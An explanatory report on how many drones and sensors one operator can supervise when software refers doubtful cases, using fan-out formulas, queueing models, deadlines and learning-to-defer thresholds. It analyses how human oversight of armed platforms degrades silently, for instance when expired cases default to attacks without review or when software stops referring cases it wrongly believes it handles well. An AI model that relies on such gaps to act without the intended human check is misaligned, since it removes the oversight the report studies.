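# How many drones and sensors one operator can supervise when doubtful cases are referred to a human

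## What it means to refer a doubtful case to a human operator

Drones, driverless vehicles and networks of sensors can work for a time without a person steering them, but most still depend on people for some decisions. When a machine's software cannot identify with confidence what it has found, or when the machine's owners do not allow it to decide alone, it passes the case to a human operator. In this report, a referral is a case passed on in this way, and a platform is the machine that sends it, whether a drone, a ground vehicle, a weapon or a fixed sensor.

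Referral lets software cover a lot of ground while a person makes the hard decisions. But one person can think about only one hard case at a time, so as an army or a delivery company adds platforms, the person's answers eventually come too late or are poor. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have been trying to find that point for more than two decades. They usually express the result as an operator-to-vehicle ratio, the number of operators on duty relative to the number of platforms they supervise, such as 1 to 20.

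### One referral from start to finish

In a 2023 robotics competition in Abu Dhabi, for example, a drone had to find one particular boat in about 10 square kilometres of sea, with no satellite navigation and no last known position for the target. *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (Barisic Kulas, Petric and Bogdan, 2025) describes the winning team's system. Before the flight, the drone received two photographs of the target. One program picked out every vessel in view, and another compared each vessel with the photographs, first by visual features and then by colour. The software graded each vessel as a target, a possible target or not a target. Once it had identified the target, the drone sent video to a command centre, where an operator confirmed or rejected the find. If the operator confirmed it, the system moved in for a closer inspection; otherwise it cleared its flags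 and began a new search.

The operator in this arrangement can correct the software when it identifies the wrong boat, but not when it misses one, because without an identification the operator gets no video and doesn't learn that a boat was there. Boats took up on average 0.65 percent of the image in one set of the competition pictures and 0.37 percent in the other, and the software could not extract enough detail to identify a target that was too far away.

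If twenty such drones report to one operator, the image first has to cross a radio link, which may be slow or jammed. It then appears on a screen while the operator is looking at something else, and stays there until the operator notices it and has dealt with any earlier cases. Before judging it, the operator has to recall which drone sent it, what that drone was looking for and what has happened since the last look. The answer travels back over the same link, and by the time it arrives both the drone and the boat have moved.

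Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, sort the human share of this delay into three kinds of wait time. A vehicle may wait while the operator works on its problem, in a queue while the operator works on another vehicle's problem, or because the operator has not realised that it needs attention. They also count the time an operator needs to reorient after switching vehicles. They assume that people can switch quickly between tasks but can solve only one complex task at a time, so cases that need careful thought will form a queue.

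*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) estimated that unnoticed problems cut the number of vehicles one operator could control by 36 percent, even in a highly automated system that should produce few queues because the vehicles acted unless the operator objected. Designers therefore put effort into alerts. The interface in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) uses stepped alerts to get the operator's attention without becoming annoying. It shows a yellow bar as a score approaches its threshold, chimes once when the score passes it, and flashes a prompt if the score stays past it for more than ten seconds.

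Reorientation takes less time per case, but the operator must do it at every switch. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a simulated robot game in which switching tasks slowed people's responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved. Such a delay hardly matters in a boat search but matters a great deal against an incoming missile. Screen layout can make reorientation harder. *FleetScape* (2026) points to interfaces that split a fleet into separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, which leave the operator to piece the scene together mentally.

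### Supervision, attention and load

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for machines and steps in when needed instead of steering them continuously. The operator in the boat search works this way and does not fly anything. Chen and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five supervisor roles: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. In the boat search, the operator plans by choosing the stretch of sea and intervenes by rejecting a wrong boat.

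Systems vary widely in how much the machine may do before the supervisor responds. A scale common in the field runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. Most of the argument about referrals concerns levels 5 and 6. At level 5, called management by consent, the computer carries out its suggestion only after a person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes within a set time. A platform's default action is what it does when no answer arrives before the deadline. By default, a drone keeps circling under management by consent but goes ahead under management by exception.

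Neither management by consent nor management by exception is best in all conditions, and the choice depends partly on which kind of failure is more acceptable. Most of the airline pilots Olson and Sarter surveyed in 1998 preferred consent in normal conditions and exception when busy or short of time, according to Chen and colleagues. The same review describes a 2006 simulation by Cummings and Mitchell in which each operator ran four drones. When plans had to change often, operators did worst with automation close to management by consent, because they could no longer take in the data and set priorities. With automation close to management by exception, they understood the current situation better but grew complacent and destroyed more wrong targets than they did at lower levels of automation.

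Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. An operator might see that a drone has stopped moving forward, understand that it is waiting for an answer to a question about a truck, and foresee that the truck will reach a village before the drone's battery runs out. People lose this grasp easily. In a 2009 experiment cited by Chen and colleagues, participants watched video from only two robots, one in the air and one on the ground, and had to report whenever a target icon jumped to a new place on the map. They missed most of the jumps, especially when the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed.

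Workload is how demanding the work feels, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire that NASA developed. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports median workload ratings of 66 and 72.5 from online participants in two simpler drone scenarios. The medians were 86 and 84.5 in two scenarios where several events happened at once and at least one drone failed to respond correctly.

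Utilisation is the share of an operator's time that tasks take up. Thirty referrals an hour at one minute each give a utilisation of 50 percent. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) used utilisation as a stand-in for workload because measuring it takes only a clock. They found that vehicles waited longer when utilisation was high. The measure is imperfect because thirty blurred boats can take the same half hour to judge as thirty obvious ones but tire the operator much more.

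The referral threshold, the level of doubt above which a machine refers a case instead of deciding it, controls which cases enter the operator's queue. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, define it with two cut-offs. A classifier, software that sorts cases into categories, gives each case a probability between 0 and 1 of being, for example, the target. With cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8, the machine rejects everything below 0.2, accepts everything at 0.8 or above, and sends the rest to a person. Widening the band between the cut-offs gives the person more work, and each added case brings a smaller gain. Reviewing a case at 0.5 prevents a machine error half the time, but reviewing one at 0.95 prevents an error only one time in twenty. These figures optimistically assume that the machine's probabilities are accurate and that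 the reviewer never errs. The cut-offs can also change. The wildlife drone's interface has a slider for its threshold, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a rule that refers a case only if the expert's queue is short enough.

### Why armed forces want one person to supervise many platforms

Each military drone still usually requires at least one trained person for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). American civil rules similarly bar one person from piloting more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, as *GURU* (2026) notes.

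On those terms every extra drone needs an extra operator, and drones have become much easier to get than operators. In September 2026 the US Army had enough small attack drones to equip every squad but had not trained enough soldiers to fly them, according to Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*. Units had accepted 12,080 drones from a single procurement round. Ukraine, which is fighting a larger country, sent more than a million drones to its frontline units in 2025 (Defense One, 2026). Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold because there are too few soldiers. The shortage of operators predates cheap drones. Nehme and Cummings already called it a significant problem for the Predator, a large American drone, in 2007, when several people typically ran one aircraft and the hope was that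 one person would eventually run several.

In *Computing on the Fly*, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) picture one person supervising fifty delivery drones and stepping in only when a drone meets a situation it hasn't been tested to handle. Beyond that, they expect teams of operators to share fleets, and the teams to shrink as the fleets grow.

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that drone autonomy is improving but still requires significant involvement from pilots. Seck (2025), in *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*, reports that the US Army is reaching a limit on how many unmanned systems its units can handle.

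### Tasking, monitoring and judging

Claims about how many drones one person can "control" often mix up three abilities that have quite different limits.

Tasking means telling platforms what to do. In a Pentagon test on 8 January 2026, a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. The contractor Auterion told Breaking Defense that one operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. With such software, giving an order takes about the same effort however many drones carry it out, so the largest reported numbers of drones per operator tend to be for tasking. The Pentagon's $100 million prize for "orchestrator" software, which would turn plain-English orders into commands for a whole formation, also mainly concerns tasking.

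Monitoring means keeping track of what the platforms are doing and noticing when something goes wrong. This does get harder as the number of platforms grows. One screen per drone stops working as fleets grow from dozens to thousands, and according to Butler and colleagues, current interfaces fail both by giving the operator too much data and by hiding problems until they spread. Better displays can raise the limit somewhat. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that people watching autonomous ground and air vehicles had better situation awareness when they were given signals they could feel than with visual signals alone, and their workload did not rise.

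The operator's task in a doubtful case is to decide it correctly. Fink and Westlake (2026), of the drone-software firm Swarmer, describe in *NATO Drones* a Ukrainian command centre where software works out which drone is best placed to continue the mission. The operator assesses what the drones have found, confirms the target and decides whether to engage. Coordination software saves the operator effort on flying the drones, but it does not shorten the time spent examining the target.

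The time an operator spends judging doubtful cases depends on how many are referred, and the number of platforms is a poor guide to that. In an invented example where each case takes one minute to judge, fifty drones over open sea that each refer one case every two hours take up 25 minutes of an operator's hour. Four drones over a crowded harbour that each refer one every four minutes take up the whole hour, leaving no time for anything else.

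An operator must also judge referred cases correctly as well as quickly. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, reviewed by Chen and colleagues, people who formed a view before seeing a target-recognition aid's answer tended to keep it even when it was worse than the aid's. People who saw the aid's answer together with the scene tended to rely on it too much. An operator who approves whatever the machine proposes can clear a long queue quickly and would score well on a count of cases handled. Fan-out, the standard estimate of how many platforms one person can keep working acceptably, has a similar weakness. Nehme and Cummings point out that its basic formulas have no link to how well the mission as a whole goes.

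### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models can cover fleets that nobody has built, and they show how waiting times grow as referrals increase. Their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about people, and they often make the simplifying assumption that the reviewer never errs, as Muric and Minton's framework does.

Laboratory experiments put real people in the operator's position and can measure their judgement directly, because the experimenter knows the right answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, participants classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy with advice from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. But the stakes in such experiments are low, and the participants often don't do this work for a living.

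Field exercises add weather, broken robots and failing radio links, but they usually involve very few operators, so one person's skill can skew the result. The only evidence from cases where a late or wrong answer had real consequences comes from air defence crews, robotaxi companies and armies at war. Nobody controls the conditions in those cases, and the organisations that hold the data choose what to publish. Fink and Westlake count more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine that used Swarmer's software, but that figure doesn't show how often an operator answered late or wrongly.

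## Formulas for how many machines one person can serve

The simplest formula for an operator's capacity uses two quantities, neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a platform can go without a person before its work drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. In principle, an engineer can measure both with a single platform and a stopwatch.

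### Fan-out

Take an invented drone that works alone for 10 minutes and then refers a case, which the operator takes 24 seconds to decide. The full cycle lasts 624 seconds. The operator spends 24 of them on this drone, or one twenty-sixth of the time, so an operator who never paused or hesitated could serve 26 such drones. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call that fraction the robot's attention demand and define fan-out as its inverse:

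$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

The "plus one" is the drone that the operator is dealing with while the other 25 fly on their own.

Either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the figure to 51. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two numbers are not independent. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might run alone for longer, but take so long to instruct that the operator ends up worse off. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down so that it takes longer to reach its next obstacle, but this raises fan-out without getting any more work done.

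Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with people steering simulated robots through mazes. They gave up on neglect time because participants didn't leave the robots alone for as long as they could have. Instead they used activity time, the time a robot keeps making progress before it stops or gets a new command. Each participant had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were moving on average. With the most intelligent of the three types of robot, the average was 5.1 when the obstacle density was 35 percent and 9.1 when it was 22 percent. The robots and the screen were the same in both mazes, so a fan-out measured over open sea is of little use for predicting fan-out in a crowded harbour.

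Olsen and Wood couldn't observe interaction time directly, since most of it is thinking. They calculated it from the other two quantities and checked whether it was the same for all three kinds of robot, as it should be with an identical interface. It was in the first two tests, but it changed in a later test that varied the robots' speed. For one kind of robot, the computed effort per interaction rose from about 2.5 to 3.5 as the number a person kept moving rose from 1.6 to 4.4. Their explanation is that every extra robot adds something to check and remember, which lengthens the interactions with all the others. If so, the formula overestimates how many robots one person can handle in large fleets, because it holds interaction time fixed.

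### Adding the time a platform waits

In the original formula, each platform gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell dropped that assumption by adding to the denominator the time a platform waits, either in the queue or unnoticed:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{wait in the queue} + \text{wait unnoticed}} + 1$$

For the invented drone, one minute of waiting per referral cuts fan-out from 26 to 8. Cummings and Mitchell used this formula to calculate a 36 percent cut in capacity for a highly automated system, and a cut of up to 67 percent with other decision aids. They present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

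The formula's estimate may not be a reliable upper limit, though, because it counts some of the operator's time twice. The formula treats each minute a case waits in the queue as a minute of the operator's time, but the operator spends that minute working on another drone, whose interaction time already includes it. This double counting lowers the estimate.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) compared four ways of estimating fan-out with what people actually managed. Twelve participants each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, and did best with somewhere between four and six. The revised formula had the advantage of giving similar estimates whichever team size supplied the measurements, but those estimates were indeed too low, at below four. The original formula's estimates rose almost as fast as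 the team size, because participants intervened often when they had two robots, which shortened the neglect time, and let the robots run when they had eight. Its estimates fell in the right range only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight. None of the four methods was consistently right, and an army that measures neglect time in a small trial could badly misjudge a large fleet.

The revised formula is also circular. It uses a measured amount of waiting as an input, but that amount depends on the number of platforms, which the formula is supposed to find.

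### Platforms that can wait and platforms that can't

The effect of a delay depends on whether the platform can safely stop. Suppose each drone in the invented example holds position after a referral and does nothing more until it gets an answer. If the drones refer cases at random moments and handling times vary, an operator with 26 drones is busy 88 percent of the time and answers in 1.8 minutes on average. About 22 drones are working at any moment. With 40 drones, the average answer takes 6 minutes, and only about 25 drones are working while the other 15 wait. The backlog stays limited because a stopped drone sends no new cases, but adding 14 drones puts only about three more to work.

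That is fine for some purposes. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes robot arms that do the easy parts of a job and wait for a person to demonstrate the hard parts. The researchers wanted the person never to be idle, so they used the same expression, one plus the ratio, as the *minimum* number of arms. It is strange to use a fleet size that guarantees the person is always busy as a safe maximum for armed drones.

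Other platforms can't wait for an operator at all. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, imagine remotely supervised cars that drive themselves except in traffic circles, where an operator must take over. The cars can't stop in traffic, so the dispatcher has to space them so that no two are in a circle at the same time. If circles take up 30 percent of the route, the fan-out formula gives 3.3 cars. In simulation, the best spacing achieved the equivalent of 2.8 cars when they took different routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one. At 70 percent, the formula gives 1.4 and the simulations 1.2 and 1.1. Even with perfect knowledge of where each car would need help, some capacity went to waste because the gaps in one car's schedule rarely matched the times when another needed the operator.

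Without that knowledge, several cars may need help at once. Nickerson and Skiena cite a remote-driving trial in which the average intervention took 161 seconds. If four cars call for help at the same time, the last one waits more than eight minutes.

### The queue of referrals

A drone that refers a blurred boat to the operator usually falls between these extremes. It keeps flying and finding new boats while the earlier case waits on the operator's screen. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, fits this well. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a project by US Navy researchers in which the tasks are the customers and the operators and software are the servers.

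The simplest version has one operator who takes cases in the order they arrive. Cases arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate $\lambda$ (lambda). When busy, the operator handles them at an average rate $\mu$ (mu). Handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most cases are short and a few are long. Utilisation is $\rho = \lambda/\mu$ (rho).

The average time from referral to answer, $T$, takes two steps to find. A new case finds on average $L$ cases ahead of it, counting the one that the operator is working on. It has to sit through those and then its own handling, so $T = (L+1)/\mu$. The average number of cases in the system is also the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so $L = \lambda T$. Putting the two together gives

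$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

In the invented example, each drone refers a case every 10 minutes, so $N$ drones send $N/10$ cases a minute. The operator takes 24 seconds per case, so can handle 2.5 a minute. With 15 drones, 1.5 cases arrive each minute and the average time $T$ is 1 minute. $T$ rises to 2 minutes with 20 drones and 10 minutes with 24. With 25 drones, cases arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, so the queue tends to lengthen as the shift goes on and $T$ grows without limit.

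So the queue breaks down one drone short of the fan-out figure of 26. The figures differ slightly because fan-out stops a drone's ten-minute clock while the operator deals with its case, whereas in the queue the drone keeps referring cases. More importantly, delays become long before that point. At 24 drones the operator is still idle 4 percent of the time, yet the average answer takes ten minutes. Going from 20 drones to 24 adds a fifth more work and makes the delay five times as long. The operator can't use a quiet spell to work on cases that haven't arrived yet, and near full load there are too few quiet spells to clear the backlog from busy ones.

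Fan-out therefore marks saturation, the point at which the operator has no time left, so a safe load has to be well below it. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example, a 70 percent limit allows 17 drones, and an answer arrives in 75 seconds on average.

The 70 percent figure may reflect more than human fatigue, since robots that never tire need a similar margin. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends a utilization limit of 60 to 70 percent for repair robots in space, because near full load a burst of faults or a failed first attempt causes very long delays. Average demand would need the equivalent of 16 to 20 robots working full time, and the margin raises that to 23 to 33.

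Some evidence suggests that spare capacity also makes people more effective. In a computer simulation, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo's *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* found that teams of operators with time to spare could outperform teams working at or near their maximum. The model assumes that each operator returns to a robot exactly when its performance falls to a lower limit and leaves exactly when it reaches an upper one. The researchers call this a severe limitation, since real operators get distracted or linger.

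Even low utilisation doesn't guarantee quick answers. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how often one robot arm needed rescuing and calculated that ten arms would occupy an operator for 8.5 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the task. They point out that these averages don't limit how many arms may need help at once or how long each one may wait.

### Deadlines

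An average delay of two minutes is too long if a boat goes out of range after one. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) concludes from tests of remote help for automated vehicles at road works that the limit on simultaneous requests depends on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable. A planner therefore needs to know the share of cases that miss their deadline, which depends on what happens to a case after its deadline passes.

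Let $d$ be the longest a case can wait before the operator starts on it. If late cases stay in the queue and the operator works through them anyway, the share that waits longer than $d$ is

$$P_{\text{late}} = \rho\, e^{-(\mu-\lambda)d}$$

With 20 drones and a deadline of one minute, the share of cases that reach the operator too late is $0.8 \times e^{-0.5}$, or 49 percent. The operator still spends 24 seconds on each of these, which delays the cases behind them.

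If the system removes each case the moment it expires, and the platform carries out its default action instead, the share that expires is

$$P_{\text{expired}} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\rho\, e^{-(\mu-\lambda)d}}{1-\rho^2 e^{-(\mu-\lambda)d}}$$

For the same 20 drones, this gives about 16 percent. Removing expired cases cuts failures by two thirds with the same operator speed and fleet size, because the operator stops working on questions that no longer matter. The table below gives both shares for a one-minute deadline. Its middle column shows the average time to an answer when late cases stay in the queue.

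| Drones | Utilisation (arrival rate ÷ handling rate) | Average time to an answer | Wait over a minute if late cases stay | Expire if removed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40 seconds | 9% | 6% |
| 15 | 60% | 1 minute | 22% | 10% |
| 17 | 68% | 1.25 minutes | 31% | 12% |
| 20 | 80% | 2 minutes | 49% | 16% |
| 24 | 96% | 10 minutes | 87% | 21% |
| 25 | 100% | no limit | 100% | 22% |

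The 70 percent rule looks much less safe with a deadline. With 17 drones, three cases in ten start late if late cases stay in the queue, or one in eight expires if the system removes them. A commander who accepts at most 5 percent late or expired cases could have 7 drones under the first arrangement or 9 under the second. The deadline therefore cuts the fan-out of 26 by about two thirds or more.

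Removing expired cases also makes the operator look less busy than the fleet's demands would suggest. With 20 drones, the operator works only 67 percent of the time, because expired cases take up none of it. A manager who monitored only the operator's workload would see a figure just under the usual limit, even though about 19 of the 120 cases an hour would go to the default action without anyone having looked at them. That might be tolerable if the default is to keep circling, but if it is to attack, about 19 attacks an hour would go ahead without the decision a person was supposed to make.

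With a deadline of zero, the second formula simplifies to $\rho/(1+\rho)$. This applies to the car in the traffic circle, which needs somebody immediately. With 20 drones, 44 percent of requests would arrive while the operator was busy, and even with five drones, 17 percent would. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses this kind of queue, with no waiting space, for supervisors who must take charge of a motorway merge as it happens. The planner sets an acceptable risk that nobody is free, then calculates how many supervisors are needed. For platforms that need immediate help, keeping this risk low requires supervisors who are idle most of the time.

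### Uneven cases and bursts

All these figures depend on the assumptions about randomness, and some of those assumptions are poor. The exponential distribution makes near-instant answers the most common kind, although, as *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* notes, handling a case rarely takes no time at all. For any other spread of handling times, a standard result called the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait before the operator starts:

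$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1+c^2}{2} \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is the average handling time and $c$ is the standard deviation of handling times divided by that average. If every case took exactly 24 seconds, $c$ would be zero and the average time to an answer at 20 drones would fall from 2 minutes to 1.2. If instead nine cases in ten took 12 seconds and the tenth took 2 minutes 12 seconds, the average handling time would still be 24 seconds and utilisation 80 percent, but the average time to an answer would be 3 minutes, because other cases would have to wait behind the long ones.

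Software that gets better at sorting boats will stop referring the easy ones, so the operator sees fewer but harder cases. A planner who keeps using the old handling time will overestimate how many drones the operator can supervise.

Operators usually have other duties, such as answering the radio. If the operator fills every free moment with jobs that average 30 seconds, vary in length as randomly as the cases do, and can't be interrupted, cases wait 30 seconds longer on average, however few drones there are.

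The assumption most likely to fail dangerously is that platforms refer cases independently of one another. Twenty drones over the same harbour encounter the same smoke and glare off the water. If the enemy deploys a kind of decoy that is new to the software, every drone that detects one will refer it as a doubtful case.

A limit on average utilisation does not protect against many referrals arriving at once. Suppose a bank of smoke makes all 20 drones refer a case at the same time. At 24 seconds each, the operator needs eight minutes to clear them. The operator can start on only three in the first minute, so the other 17 miss a one-minute deadline. Yet if nothing else happened in that hour, the operator's utilisation would be 13 percent.

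Smaller bursts also lengthen the wait. If cases always came in groups of $b$, with no change in the total number, the average time to an answer would be multiplied by $(b+1)/2$. For groups of four, it would be two and a half times as long, rising from 2 minutes to 5 at 20 drones and from 75 seconds to just over 3 minutes at 17. A real burst may be worse, since a drone that is still in the smoke ten seconds later may well refer another case.

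Nickerson and Skiena compare the problem to a call centre, where a local emergency overloads the local lines. Better-prepared companies keep a backup centre in another time zone, which they assume will be less busy. Fleet operators face the same problem, as one robotaxi company did when San Francisco lost power in December 2025. A planner who measures neglect time and interaction time on ordinary days still can't predict the size of the worst burst of requests, because that depends on how much the platforms have in common.

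### Operators who speed up or slow down

The last doubtful assumption is that the operator always works at the same speed. With 20 drones, if the average case takes 30 seconds instead of 24, cases arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, and the average delay grows from 2 minutes without limit. With 17 drones, the same slowdown raises the average delay from 75 seconds to 3 minutes 20 seconds.

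The evidence is mixed on whether people get faster or slower as they supervise more robots. Olsen and Wood's results suggest that each interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows. In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, interactions were a little over two seconds shorter with teams of eight robots than with teams of two. Psychologists often appeal to the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines. On that view, boredom slows an operator with too little to do, and strain slows one with too much.

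Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, built the law into a model of a queue. *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2019) explains that their operator has a level of utilisation that rises during work and falls during rest. The time a task takes depends on that level. A busy spell can therefore raise the operator's utilisation and slow the work, which lengthens the queue and leaves no time for utilisation to fall again. A burst of work that lasts a few minutes could leave an operator slow long after it ends.

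Savla and Frazzoli's remedy is to release the next case only when the operator has finished the last one and their utilisation has fallen below a threshold, even if other cases are waiting. They proved that, with a suitable threshold, this rule keeps the queue bounded at the highest arrival rate that any rule could sustain. An operator forced to rest can therefore get through more cases in the long run than one who takes the next case at once.

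The proof requires tasks that arrive at regular intervals and all involve the same amount of work, conditions that referrals caused by a bank of smoke would be far from meeting. Savla and Frazzoli's model also simplifies how the operator's speed changes, because the operator's state when a task begins determines how long it will take. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes a later model in which speed keeps changing during the task.

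How much this matters depends on how sharply operators slow down, and they may not slow down much at moderate utilisation. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) assumes that the time an operator needs to perceive a task and respond is high only at extreme levels of utilisation. Its system inserts idle time to keep the operator away from the upper extreme, so it can treat this response time as constant. If that assumption is right, the simple queue is a fair guide at 17 drones but a poor one at 24. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts fan-out into a model that predicts an operator's failures in real time, so a supervisor need not rely on a single average for the whole shift.

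Enforced rest is a problem when cases have deadlines. With a one-minute limit, some of the cases on hold will expire while the operator recovers. Savla and Frazzoli's result concerns only whether the queue stays finite, a much weaker condition than answering in time.

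## Models of which cases to refer and in what order to answer them

The formulas above assume a fixed flow of referrals, but software can decide which cases reach the operator and in what order. Good choices shorten the delays that matter without adding an operator or grounding a drone.

### Who is more likely to be right

A fixed referral threshold, an idea that goes back to 1970, doesn't account for whether a person would do better than the machine. Suppose the software is 70 percent sure that a shape in fog is a fishing boat, and operators are right about such images only 60 percent of the time. With a threshold of 80 percent, the software would refer the case, and the answer would be worse on average.

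Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate how likely the software and the person each are to be right, and give the case to whichever is more likely. Taken literally, this rule overloads the best people. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that if one analyst is better than the software and every colleague on all cases, the rule sends that analyst every case.

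One method adds a quota of cases for each analyst. For every case in a batch, the software estimates how likely each analyst is to decide it correctly, then searches for the best assignment of the whole batch within the quotas. In tests on bank-account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average.

Alves and colleagues also object to a common way of training such systems, in which the classifier specialises in the cases it will keep and is not penalised for errors on those it will refer. If no human is available, the classifier then has to decide the cases it is worst at. This objection is serious for a drone that may lose its radio link.

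Even with a quota, too many cases can arrive at once. A daily quota of 200, for example, allows twenty in one minute. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the same weakness in fixed thresholds on social media. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms typically send a post to a reviewer if its score falls between two fixed cut-offs. When borderline posts surge or few reviewers are on duty, that range is too wide and posts wait too long. In quiet periods it is too narrow, and the machine makes mistakes that idle reviewers could have prevented.

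### A threshold that moves with the queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, from October 2026, derives the best threshold for a machine that shares a queue of limited length with human experts. The machine should refer a case only if

$$c_e\,(1-h) > M(b)$$

Here $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong machine decision and $h$ is the probability that the machine is right, so the left side is the expected cost of letting the machine decide. $M(b)$ is the cost of adding a case when $b$ are already in the queue. It includes the expert's effort, the case's own wait and the delay it adds to later cases. Since $M(b)$ grows with $b$, a longer queue requires a lower $h$ to justify a referral.

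The invented drones from the previous section can illustrate the effect. Together, 15 of them produce $\lambda = 1.5$ cases a minute, and the operator can handle $\mu = 2.5$. In this example, the penalty is 100 points for a wrong machine decision, 5 for the operator's effort in each review, and another 5 for each minute that a case spends waiting or under review.

A case that joins $b$ others waits an average of $(b+1)/\mu$ minutes for its answer. It also delays every case that arrives before the queue next empties. If the software refers all of those later cases, the total extra time is $(b+1)/(\mu-\lambda)$, which is $b+1$ minutes here. Adding a case therefore loses $5 + 5(b+1)$ points.

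| Cases already with the operator | Cost of adding one more | Refer if the machine is less sure than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 90% |
| 1 | 15 points | 85% |
| 3 | 25 points | 75% |
| 5 | 35 points | 65% |
| 8 | 50 points | 50% |

When the software identifies a boat with 80 percent confidence, the expected penalty for error is 20 points. The software refers the boat to the operator if the operator has at most one other case, and otherwise decides alone. With eight cases in the queue it refers nothing, because on a yes-or-no question it is always at least 50 percent sure of its preferred answer.

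These thresholds are slightly too low, because the rule would keep some of the later cases out of the queue. With three cases ahead, counting only the new case's own wait gives a threshold of 87 percent, so the true threshold is between 75 and 87 percent.

The paper's experiments used language models answering mathematics and medical exam questions, with simulated experts who were always right. On the medical questions, when experts could finish a case in only a fifth of the rounds, the queue was full 41 to 56 percent of the time under rules that ignored it. Those rules' regret, the extra loss compared with the best possible rule, was more than 200 times that of the best queue-aware version. When the experts answered every case before the next one arrived, taking account of the queue made no difference.

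Shorter queues reduce accuracy. In another simulation, a hundredfold increase in the penalty for waiting cut the share of cases referred from 50 to 23 percent, and the share answered correctly from 91 to 81 percent. A moving threshold therefore keeps answers prompt by referring a smaller share of doubtful cases to a human when such cases are most common. Two identical boats could be treated differently because one appeared on a quiet morning and the other during a rush.

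Lykouris and Weng derive a similar rule in a different way. Their software sends a post to human review if the expected harm of leaving it to the machine exceeds the estimated delay that reviewing it would cause, based on how many similar posts are waiting. In a simulation where staffing repeatedly dropped from nine reviewers to two, their rule stayed close to the benchmark throughout. A competing rule that used the arrival rates and staffing, but not the actual length of the queue, did much worse. A planner who sets a different threshold for each shift would therefore still miss much of the benefit.

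### Learning only from referred cases

All this depends on a good estimate of how often the machine is right, and the machine's stated confidence can be a poor guide. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* measured confidence by asking a language model each question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. On the medical questions, accuracy barely changed with agreement until all 20 answers matched, and even then the larger model tested was right only 79 percent of the time.

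The software could learn its true accuracy from the operator's corrections, but it gets those only for cases that it refers. Suppose it happens to be right about the first few grey patrol boats it refers. Its estimate of its accuracy on grey patrol boats will then be high, and it will stop referring them. If those first few results were luck, the estimate will stay wrong, because no one checks its later decisions about these boats.

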